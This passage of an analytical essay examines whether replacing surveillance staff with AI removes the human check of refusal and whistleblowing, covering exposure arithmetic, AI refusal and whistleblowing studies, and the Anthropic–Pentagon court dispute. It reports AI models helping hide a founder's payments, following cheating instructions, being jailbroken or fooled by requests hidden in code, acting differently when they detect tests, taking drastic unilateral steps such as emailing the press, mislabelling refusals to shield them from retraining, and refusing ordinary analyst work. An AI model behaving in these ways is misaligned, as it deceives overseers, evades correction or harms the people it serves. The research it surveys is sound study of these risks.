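| Translator (Gun) | Only if the agency still asked linguists for help | Yes, if the request stated its purpose | They could report it, but software could do the translation | Much weaker |
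| Recording checker (Bucur) | Probably not, since software can check recordings and forms | Only if the software showed them the gaps | Only if the job still existed | Mostly gone |
| Watch officer (the Unit 8200 lieutenant) | Not if sensors reported directly | Perhaps, if someone explained the order | Refusal would no longer cause a delay | Mostly gone |
| Company technician (Klein) | Yes, if the abuse needed new equipment or storage | Yes for bulk copying, but rarely for one target | They could report it | Survives |
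| System administrator (Snowden) | Yes, though with tighter controls | Yes, if documents explained the programme | They could report it, under close monitoring | Survives for now |
| Government lawyer (Tamm) | Yes, while people prepare court applications | Yes, if the procedure looked abnormal | They could do both | Survives |
| Senior official (Comey) | Yes, if the agency needed their approval | Yes, with honest legal advice | They could do both, and refusal could stop the work | Survives |

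Bucur's job shows how better record-keeping can weaken the check. Modern software would probably reject forms as incomplete as the ones that made him suspicious, which would prevent careless or openly irregular taps. But a determined official would then enter something plausible in every field, and the register would look as orderly as the form in the Brussels example.

The email Gun received was different because it stated its purpose, so she could understand it without piecing together data. An agency with good translation software would have less reason to send such a request to its linguists. Gun would then not have learned the request's purpose, though the managers who wrote it would still know.

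Tamm's job is less secure than the table suggests. If software drafted the court applications and sent the unusual ones directly to the chief judge, a lawyer in his position might never learn that a separate route existed. The law can require a human signature, but one lawyer can sign applications that once passed through a whole office.

Leaders also have more control over who holds some of the remaining jobs than others. An agency head has little say over the politics or conscience of each of several hundred translators, but can carefully choose a general counsel or a deputy. Technical staff are harder to select for loyalty because the agency needs their skills and some of them work for its suppliers. They may therefore be the most independent people left who can see a new programme, though they are badly placed to recognise when an individual target is improper.

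## How much does the number of people involved affect the chance of exposure?

The more people know about an abuse, the more likely one of them is to expose it. If the chance of exposure is small, cutting the number of people to a tenth cuts the chance to roughly a tenth. To keep the chance the same after a hundred engineers replace a thousand analysts, each engineer would have to be about ten times as likely to speak as each analyst was. Nobody can reliably say how large the chance is for a real agency, because the only estimates come from a few exposed secrets.

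### Grimes's formula

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, made the best-known attempt to calculate the chance of exposure. Grimes, a physicist, wanted to test popular theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, which he thought would have needed too many people to stay secret. His formula for the chance L that a secret comes out within t years is:

L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

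N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The constant e is about 2.718.

Ross derives the formula in *Can You Keep a Secret?*. If p is the chance that one person talks in a given year, the chance that one person keeps quiet is 1 − p, the chance that two people both do is (1 − p)^2, and the chance that N people all do is (1 − p)^N. Subtracting that last figure from 1 gives the chance that at least one of them talks that year. Grimes treats the result as the average number of exposures per year and multiplies it by the number of years, t. He then uses the Poisson distribution, a standard tool for counting rare, independent events. If such an event happens m times on average, the chance that it never happens is e^(−m), and the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − e^(−m).

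To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that had come out: the NSA internet surveillance that Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis, and bad forensic science at the FBI's laboratory. He assumed that each secret had reached at least a 50 per cent chance of exposure by the time it came out, and worked backwards to p. For the NSA he used 30,000 people and six years, which gives a p of 0.00000409, or about four in a million. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people and 25 years, gives almost the same figure. The FBI laboratory, with 500 people and six years, gives 0.000245, which is 60 times as high.

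Grimes used the lowest figure to give people trying to keep a secret the best possible odds. The table shows the chance of exposure within six years at his lowest and highest values of p.

| People who know | With p from the NSA case | With p from the FBI case |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 50% | Over 99% |
| 3,000 | 7% | 96% |
| 300 | 0.7% | 35% |

Grimes assumed the 50 per cent chance for 30,000 people in order to find p, so the rest of that column shows only how the chance shrinks as the group gets smaller. An agency can learn little from the formula about its own secrets, because the two columns differ so much. To keep the chance of exposure below 5 per cent for ten years, it could let 1,257 people know at the lower value of p, but only about 21 at the higher one. At either value, though, it could keep a secret longer by telling fewer people, which was part of the reasoning behind the NSA's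 2013 plan to cut its administrators.

### When the number of people changes

The formula works if N stays the same throughout. Grimes also applied it to secrets whose keepers gradually die or leave, and got those results wrong because he used the number of people left at the end for the whole period. Within days, a reader using the name nmrqip pointed out the error on the journal's website. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016) noted that some of the curves rose and then fell, as if a secret could come out and later become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this by adding up the risk over time, using the number of people who knew at each moment. The results for groups of constant size did not change.

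The correction matters for an agency that is cutting staff. Suppose 3,000 people know of a programme for three years, and automation then reduces that number to 300 for another three years. At Grimes's lower p, the corrected formula gives a 3.9 per cent chance of exposure over the six years. The original formula gives 0.7 per cent because it counts only the remaining 300 people for the whole period.

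Even 3.9 per cent may be too low, because people who leave an agency still remember what they did there. Christopher Pyle and Mark Klein both left their jobs before disclosing what they knew. Automation therefore does more to protect a new secret than one that thousands of former employees already know.

### Problems with the estimate

The figure of 30,000 was the NSA's entire staff, and Grimes acknowledged that far fewer would have known about the surveillance. He chose it because a larger N produces a lower p. That caution suited his purpose, but it makes his p too low for a group whose members all know the secret. If only 3,000 people had known, the same calculation would give a p ten times as high, and a group of 3,000 would have a 50 per cent chance of exposure instead of 7 per cent.

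Stellar Wind, the warrantless surveillance that began in 2001, allows a rough check of Grimes's p because investigators recorded how many people the government had told. The NSA's director first explained it to 80 or 90 people. More than 500 had clearance for it by June 2002, according to the NSA inspector general's report that EFF quotes, and emptywheel's *Working Thread NSA IG Report* (2013) puts the number at 3,000 by January 2007. Even if all 3,000 had known from the start, Grimes's p would imply only about a 5 per cent chance of exposure by December 2005, when the New York Times published its story. But the reporters found nearly a dozen current and former officials who would talk.

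His figure for p probably understates how often people who know a troubling secret disclose it, though one case can't prove this, since unlikely things do happen. Counting clearances also misses some people who can disclose a secret. Thomas Tamm, one of the newspaper's sources, had no clearance for the programme.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes studied only secrets that came out, and that nobody can count the rest. This makes people seem more talkative than they are. Grimes admitted this possibility but thought his generous estimates of N more than made up for it. He may be right, but he was guessing at the relative size of two unknown errors. SHAMROCK, the NSA's collection of telegrams, ran for thirty years without an insider exposing it, and a sample that included such cases might give a much lower p.

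The paper also draws on only three cases. Martin Robbins, commenting on the journal's website, argued that nobody could derive a general value of p from three estimates when one was more than 50 times the others. The paper's editor replied that three estimates were better than none. The cases differ too. The Tuskegee doctors had published their work in medical journals, so a doubter could look it up in a library, while Snowden had to copy secret files and flee abroad.

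Hagen also objects that Grimes dates the Tuskegee secret from 1947, when doctors began withholding penicillin, although they had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting all forty years would lower the estimate of p for that case by more than a third. But Hagen goes too far in treating a secret that lasted forty years as simple proof that Grimes is wrong, because at Grimes's own lower estimate of p, about one in three secrets with 6,700 keepers would last that long.

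Hagen's more useful criticism is that a disclosure does not always expose the secret. Grimes assumed that a single leak was enough. Hagen replies that Klein, William Binney and Thomas Drake all revealed something about the NSA's surveillance before Snowden, but that Snowden had proof. He somewhat understates the effect of the earlier disclosures, which helped to bring about new surveillance law. Still, a realistic p would have to account for a person's willingness to speak, the quality of their evidence and the chance that somebody acts on it. Hagen accepts that, other things being equal, a secret is more likely to come out when more people know it.

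### A thousand analysts or a hundred engineers

Grimes assumes that everyone has the same probability, p, of exposing the secret. In an automated agency, however, the staff who remain may be able to see and prove more or less than those who left.

Suppose 1,000 analysts work on an abusive programme, and each has a 0.0001 chance of exposing it in a given year, or one in 10,000. For the programme to stay secret for five years, all of them must keep quiet every year. The chance that at least one speaks is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5,000, or 39 per cent. The agency then replaces them with 100 engineers who are five times as likely to speak, at 0.0005 a year. Now the chance over five years is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^500, or 22 per cent. (Grimes's formula gives 38 and 22 per cent. It comes out slightly lower because it ignores the possibility that two people speak in the same year.)

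To bring the chance back to 39 per cent, each engineer's p would have to be 0.001, ten times an analyst's. The chance of exposure depends almost entirely on N multiplied by p, so if staff are cut tenfold, p must rise tenfold to keep the chance the same. All these figures are invented, and the known cases do not show how likely engineers are to disclose abuse compared with analysts.

The comparison also makes automation look better than it is, because most agencies already had engineers. If the 1,000 analysts and 100 engineers had worked side by side, the chance that someone would speak within five years would have been 53 per cent. Removing the analysts lowers it to 22 per cent, and the engineers would have to become three times as likely to speak to bring it back to 53 per cent.

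Making people more willing to report abuse doesn't help if nobody still involved understands the abuse. In the Brussels example, if software reads the consultant's mail, the number of people who could report the order's real purpose may fall from one to zero.

### People who differ and people who follow

An average can hide large differences between people. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 analysts would never speak, while each of the other ten has a 1 per cent chance of speaking each year. The average is still 0.0001, and the chance that someone speaks within five years is still about 39 per cent. But a director who could identify those ten and move them to other work would reduce that chance to zero while keeping 99 per cent of the staff in place. Having many people involved therefore protects the public less if an agency can predict who will object, for instance by using software to search employees'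 messages for signs of disloyalty.

People also influence one another. A scandal may encourage others to come forward, as Pyle's article did in the Army, and a harsh prosecution may silence a whole office. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) leaves out this influence by assuming that exposures are independent and that past events do not affect the chance of a future one.

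Adding people raises the chance of exposure much less when they all rely on the same assurance. Suppose a legal memorandum has a 50 per cent chance of convincing all 1,000 analysts that the programme is lawful, in which case none of them speaks. If it fails, each is twice as likely to speak as before. The average p is unchanged, but the chance that someone speaks within five years falls from 39 to 32 per cent. With 10,000 analysts, the chance would be only 50 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if they decided independently.

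### The same arithmetic for refusal

The chance of refusal is easier to calculate because people refuse when they receive an order, so the calculation doesn't have to account for years. If an order needs n people, and each has a chance q of refusing, then the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If q is 2 per cent, the chance of at least one refusal is 64 per cent when the order needs 50 people and 10 per cent when it needs five. Each of the five would need about an 18 per cent chance of refusing to match the larger group.

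Pressure to conform makes the figure for 50 people too high. An employee who sees 49 colleagues carry out an order may conclude that it must be lawful, or decide not to be the only one who causes trouble. If the 50 work in five teams of ten, and everyone in a team does what its leader does, only the five leaders decide independently. The chance of a refusal is then 10 per cent, and cutting the staff to those five leaders would not lower it. A smaller group might be more willing to refuse, because its members can't assume that somebody else will object.

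Replacing people who refuse makes an even bigger difference. The calculation assumes that one refusal stops the order, but most of the people in the known cases could be replaced unless they acted together or time was short. Suppose the head can find one substitute for each of the 50 people, and each substitute also has a 2 per cent chance of refusing. A job then goes undone only if both people refuse, a chance of 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. The chance that at least one of the 50 jobs goes undone is then 2 per cent, compared with 64 per cent when nobody could be replaced. With software that can do the job, the head would not need a substitute.

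When an employee refuses an abusive order and the agency head asks someone else to carry it out, one more person knows about the order, and the employee who refused still knows too. Replacing people can therefore get the order carried out while making it more likely that somebody exposes it.

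## Do AI systems refuse or report where a person might?

Language models refuse some harmful orders, and in tests a few have reported wrongdoing without anyone telling them to. But in the most direct comparison, they obeyed instructions to cheat far more often than people did. Their behaviour also changes with their instructions and tools. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, so a thousand copies are a much weaker check than a thousand people.

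### People and machines told to cheat

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues gave people and language models the same dishonest instructions. In the main task, someone rolls a die ten times in private and earns a cent for every point they report, so they earn the most by reporting ten sixes, whatever they rolled. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent that would report for them. They then gave the instructions to 975 other people, who were paid for following them, and to four models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

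When the instructions called for full cheating, Llama complied 79 per cent of the time and the other three models 98 per cent. In a second task, where participants could evade a tax that went to the Red Cross, the models complied about 60 per cent of the time. People complied with only about 25 to 40 per cent of such instructions across the two tasks, although refusing cost them money. The wording of the die-roll instructions did not explain the gap, since models also obeyed instructions written for people, and many people refused those written for machines.

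The researchers then added warnings. A flat ban on misreporting the die, placed right after the user's instruction, reduced cheating more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. An agency could add such a ban automatically, but someone would first have to foresee the particular abuse.

Machines can also make it easier to ask for something wrong. In a separate experiment with 597 people, 95 per cent of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Others used a dial to set how far a machine should favour profit over accuracy, so they never had to tell it explicitly to lie, and only about 15 per cent of them chose honesty. In the Brussels example, the head of the office might hesitate to ask an analyst to write a misleading reason, but be more comfortable telling a program to find whatever is useful about the aide.

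The experiments may exaggerate how much more often people would refuse than AI systems inside an agency. Participants who refused lost only a few cents, while an analyst who refuses can lose her clearance. Most of the staff in the known cases obeyed. The four models tested are also old.

### Requests for surveillance and power

Newer models refuse some requests that resemble the work of an abusive agency. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese, on 768 requests. The models refused 23.6 per cent of requests to gain power at someone else's expense, but only 3.1 per cent of requests to gain it at nobody's expense. They refused 13.8 per cent of requests to take power from one person and 41.3 per cent of requests to take it from a whole society. If that pattern holds inside an agency, a model would be more likely to refuse to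 help with a coup than to refuse the Brussels order, which targets one aide.

These figures need careful reading because the requests described a goal without any illegal method, so helping was not always wrong, and because the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.3 per cent for the most compliant model to 35.2 per cent for the least. Models that refused many of the power-grab requests also tended to refuse the control requests, which involved no shift in power. Much of the difference between models therefore seems to reflect general caution rather than a particular concern about power.

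Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, typed surveillance requests into ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. One request was for the specifications of a hidden network of microphones in an apartment. ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of 55 plain requests, and with 40 of 55 that used known tricks for getting around a model's restrictions. Some answers began with a refusal but then supplied the instructions. Hussain and Vincent chose the requests to show what ChatGPT could produce, and some had ordinary uses, so the results do not show how often it would help with surveillance in general.

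A model can also help with abuse because it fails to detect what a task is for. *The Dictatorship Eval*, by the political scientist Andy Hall, tests models with requests based on what authoritarian governments have done, such as building a mass surveillance system or searching a company's user data for the government's critics. Some models refused direct requests, but all of them complied when Hall hid the request in code. A human programmer might have missed it too, and the Brussels order would be at least as hard to recognise.

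An agency can also avoid the developer's control by running an open-weight model, which anyone may download and alter, on its own computers. *SocialHarmBench* (2025) tested models on 585 politically harmful requests and found that Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, could be made to comply as much as 97 to 98 per cent of the time in areas such as propaganda.

Refusal can even work against someone who is resisting abuse. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether 18 versions of various models would help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or made by an illegitimate authority. The least helpful version did so in 7.7 per cent of cases and Grok-4, the most helpful, in 58 per cent. But Grok-4 also helped in a third of the cases where the rule deserved to be followed, so it was not a better judge of rules. The models discussed what was wrong with a bad rule in more than half of the cases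 involving one, but often still refused to help. Constantin Bucur had to break a rule to take the tapes of intercepted calls in Bucharest, and many of these models would probably have declined to help him.

None of these studies tested a classified or government version of a model. Such a version may have different instructions or extra training, so its refusal rate could differ considerably from the public version's.

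### Reporting without instructions

In 2025, Kushal Agrawal, Frank Xiao, Guido Bergman and Asa Cooper studied whether models report wrongdoing on their own, and built a set of test scenarios called WhistleBench. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) quotes their definition, under which a model whistleblows if it tries to send information beyond the conversation without the user telling it to or confirming that it should. This is broader than the usual meaning, because the recipient can be the organisation's own compliance office as well as a regulator or a newspaper.

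Agrawal and his colleagues found that how often models reported wrongdoing varied widely between model families. Models reported more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when the task was more complicated or when they had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. An intelligence agency would normally give its software detailed procedures and would have little reason to encourage it to act morally.

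Anthropic had already described such behaviour in May 2025, in the system card (the developer's report on testing) for Claude Opus 4. When the model had access to a computer's command line, had been told to act boldly and saw evidence of serious wrongdoing, it often took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing the press and the police. In one example it wrote to American regulators about falsified drug-trial data.

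Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) examined more systematically what leads models to report wrongdoing. Petri is a testing tool in which one model simulates the people and computer systems around the model under test, and another scores the result. Anthropic placed models in invented organisations, gave them a routine job such as summarising documents, and buried evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Models were more likely to report it outside the organisation when they worked autonomously than when they answered to a user, in which case they usually just told the user. They were also less likely to report it outside if the organisation's leaders seemed uninvolved, and then preferred to raise it internally.

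A careful employee might behave similarly, but the models also made strange mistakes. Some tried to report a company for putting clean water into the ocean. The files said the water was safe but also contained messages about keeping the matter quiet. Anthropic suspects that the models were partly responding to the files' resemblance to a cover-up story. Nearly everyone in an intelligence agency writes messages about keeping things quiet, so a model with this weakness could raise many false alarms there.

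Anthropic says it has used Petri in the safety assessment of every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures for 2026 models. The researchers used Petri to run two workplace scenarios 20 times with each of 13 models. In the first, the founder of a failing company asks the model to tidy up files that show he paid himself $35,000. In the second, the model works at an AI company and finds evidence that a published safety claim is false, but the company's leaders tell it to drop the matter.

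| Model | Altered records that could expose the founder (of 20 runs) | Tried to send secret information outside the company (of 20 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 0 |
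| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 0 |

The table does not reliably rank the models. Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenarios while testing them on certain models, which may have made those models look worse or better than the rest. With only twenty runs, a count of zero is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 16 per cent. Still, many of the models helped to hide the payment in most runs, and none frequently raised its concerns with outsiders.

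In the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 altered the records in some runs. But in one run it refused to send investors a misleading notice, and in another it warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop.

A model can also try to report wrongdoing through a person. In one run of the second scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors but found that the company had blocked its messages. It then gave a nervous employee the evidence, told her which outside channels she could use and helped her write an innocent-looking question to researchers at other companies. It warned her of the risk to her job and said it was not asking her to be a whistleblower. At an agency that still employed people, a machine might therefore prompt an insider to disclose abuse.

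Lynch and colleagues count this as a failure, and developers' published rules discourage it. OpenAI's rules forbid a model to act "as an enforcer of laws or morality", and give whistleblowing as an example. Anthropic's rules tell Claude to choose the most cautious course, such as raising concerns or declining to continue. People disagree about whether models ought to report, but the low numbers in the last column are what the companies intended, and further training could lower them again.

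### Tests that look like tests

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic found that many of Petri's invented conversations contained clues that they were tests, such as messages dated before the model's training. In a third scenario from Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation.

A model can also detect that it is being tested without mentioning it in its output. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of attempted blackmail in a well-known test scenario then rose from zero to about 7 per cent. If test awareness affects refusal in a similar way, published tests may overstate how often models refuse in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic, which may reduce the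 problem.

Results also depend on the form of the test. *AuAu* (2026) found that 17 models often agreed with authoritarian statements in questionnaires but produced far fewer authoritarian answers on realistic tasks. A model's stated attitude to whistleblowers is similarly poor evidence of what it will do. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), four leading models attributed kinder motives to a whistleblower at a clinic than human respondents did, but a model that describes whistleblowers favourably may still delete the evidence when a user asks.

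### A thousand copies of one model

Suppose an agency replaces 1,000 analysts with 1,000 copies of one model. If each analyst had a 2 per cent chance of refusing an abusive order and decided independently, at least one would almost certainly refuse. But the copies have the same training and probably receive the same instructions, so if one fails to see what is wrong with the order, the others probably will too. In the extreme case, where each copy also has a 2 per cent chance of refusing but all the copies always agree, the chance that any of them refuses is 2 per cent, the same as for a single analyst.

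People differ in ways that an agency did not choose. One analyst may have a cousin in politics, another may have read about MINARET, and a third may dislike the boss. Perry Fellwock turned against the NSA's work partly because he had gone to see the bodies after a bombing raid. Copies of a model have no separate lives, so a thousand of them would judge an order more like one person than like a thousand different people.

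Copies of a model can decide the same case differently because their output is partly random, so they are not exactly one conscience. If they always agreed, every number in the table above would be 0 or 20. They may be more like one person who faces the same decision on a thousand different days, in different moods but with the same upbringing and the same gaps in knowledge.

This randomness is a limited safeguard because a user who doesn't get what he wants can start again. GPT-5.5 left the founder's records alone in 7 of 20 runs. If each attempt had the same odds, the chance of it doing so five times in a row would be 0.35^5, or about 0.5 per cent. Unlike an employee who refuses, a copy of the model usually keeps no memory of the order once the session ends, so nobody learns of the refusal unless the system records it and someone reads the record.

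If an agency ran a thousand copies of a model that disclosed secrets in one run out of 20, though, about 50 of them would disclose secrets, and no agency has ever had that many whistleblowers over one order. The agency would very likely discover this in testing and block the model's outside messages or have it retrained. Either change would affect every copy at once, whereas a director who wanted a more obedient staff would have to replace people one by one.

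For the same reason, a second copy of a model is a poor independent check on the first. Lynch and colleagues took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order, either to help with mass surveillance or to cause distress to other AI systems. They asked various models to label whether it had followed its instructions. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the researchers told the models that developers would use that label to train such refusals away. Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62 to 86 per cent of their answers, compared with 1 to 14 per cent for four models from other companies.

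When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a "compliant" label would count against the refusal, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74 to 3 per cent. They had picked refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the test does not compare companies' models fairly. But it does show related models sharing a bias, in this case towards protecting a refusal. They could just as easily share a bias towards overlooking abuse.

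Agreement between copies would strengthen the check if the model reliably recognised and refused abusive orders. Every copy would refuse at once, as the Justice Department's leaders threatened to do in 2004, and the agency could not bypass them one at a time. The agency could still switch to another model, and the models that Martorell and colleagues tested offer a wide choice. In an experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people picked an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

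## Should AI models used by governments refuse unlawful surveillance tasks?

A model that refused plainly illegal surveillance would restore part of the check that is lost when automation replaces employees who might refuse, and hardly anyone argues openly that a model should help an agency break the law. People disagree about who decides what is legal when officials have a lawyer's opinion approving an order, and about whether a supplier may add its own limits. Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over supplier limits in 2026. Two courts reached opposite results under different statutes, and neither decided whether a model should refuse.

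### The case for refusal

In their 2025 article "Law-Following AI", Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should obey their users only within the law. An official has a personal reason to refuse a criminal order, because carrying it out can mean prison. An agency that replaces the official with an ordinary AI agent loses that safeguard, since software can't be imprisoned. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents that would break the law for their users "AI henchmen". They want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, starting with the most important rules, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

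A law-following agent would refuse surveillance tasks only if they were illegal, so it would still help with legal surveillance that its designers found distasteful.

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, says that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and that replacing those helpers with AI might remove a check. It therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures of power, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

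Under the constitution, Claude should also look beyond the law, which may fail to prevent abuses of power, and consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable, and is acting openly. Openness is a poor test for an intelligence agency, which conceals its lawful work too. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so the public cannot learn from it how Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, would respond to the same order.

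### The case for "all lawful uses"

Under an "all lawful uses" clause, a supplier may not restrict any use of its AI that the law permits. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put such language into every contract for AI services.

The main argument for the clause is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected the people who write a company's terms of service. A practical argument is that a commander who relies on a model needs to know beforehand that it will work. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, objected to letting one company's "whims" constrain his agency. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, supported the Pentagon in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a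 company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a crucial supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

The clause is weak because the executive usually decides first what "lawful" means. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) raises this concern about the current administration's approach to international law. The problem is worse in surveillance, because the legal reasoning may be secret and the people it affects can't challenge it.

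OpenAI accepted the clause on 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Its first published terms allowed all lawful purposes and listed laws that the Pentagon would follow, including the Fourth Amendment and FISA. Within days, after criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment that ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The NSA and other military intelligence agencies would need a further agreement to use the service. OpenAI also kept control of its own safety software. These limits resemble those Anthropic wanted, but the word "intentional" could still allow surveillance of Americans whose messages an agency collects while targeting someone else.

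Google's terms are known only from press reports of April 2026. According to those reports, its classified contract allows the government to use its AI for any lawful purpose. The contract states that the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Google also reportedly agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. If so, the government could ask Google to stop the AI from refusing a task.

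### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The terms of use allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

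That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop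 using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. One, from 2010, concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, and challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notices, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

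Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Employees of OpenAI and Google were among those who filed briefs supporting it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Two courts, two statutes

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the 2010 statute did not apply. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to models after the Pentagon deployed them. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin added that the Pentagon was free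 to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, read the 2018 act to cover the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to perform. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

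Anthropic cannot access deployed models, but this did not settle the matter, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon would soon need newer ones. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that, on free speech, the majority found the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the two rulings conflict less than their results suggest.

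Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had already called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She thought that "manipulate", listed beside words such as "sabotage", meant deliberate subversion, and that Congress did not have in mind a company that openly enforces its contract. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

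The majority's reasoning could also apply to law-following AI. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might stop Claude from performing functions the department "deems contractually authorized and necessary". If a supplier trained a model to refuse illegal surveillance, officials who believed a particular programme was legal could describe the model's refusal in the same terms. No court has had to decide such a case, and a judge might well treat a refusal based on a criminal statute differently from one based on a company's own policy.

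On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse predicted that day that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

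For now the Pentagon may remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic's products were "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a longer list than the two limits in Lin's account of the negotiations.

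### What Claude refused to do

The requests that Claude is known to have refused had little to do with illegal surveillance. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the appeals court's record describes Claude refusing requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Analysts need help with such material. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which criticizes the ruling's effect on contractors, notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the court relied on these refusals even though Anthropic had later resolved the problems.

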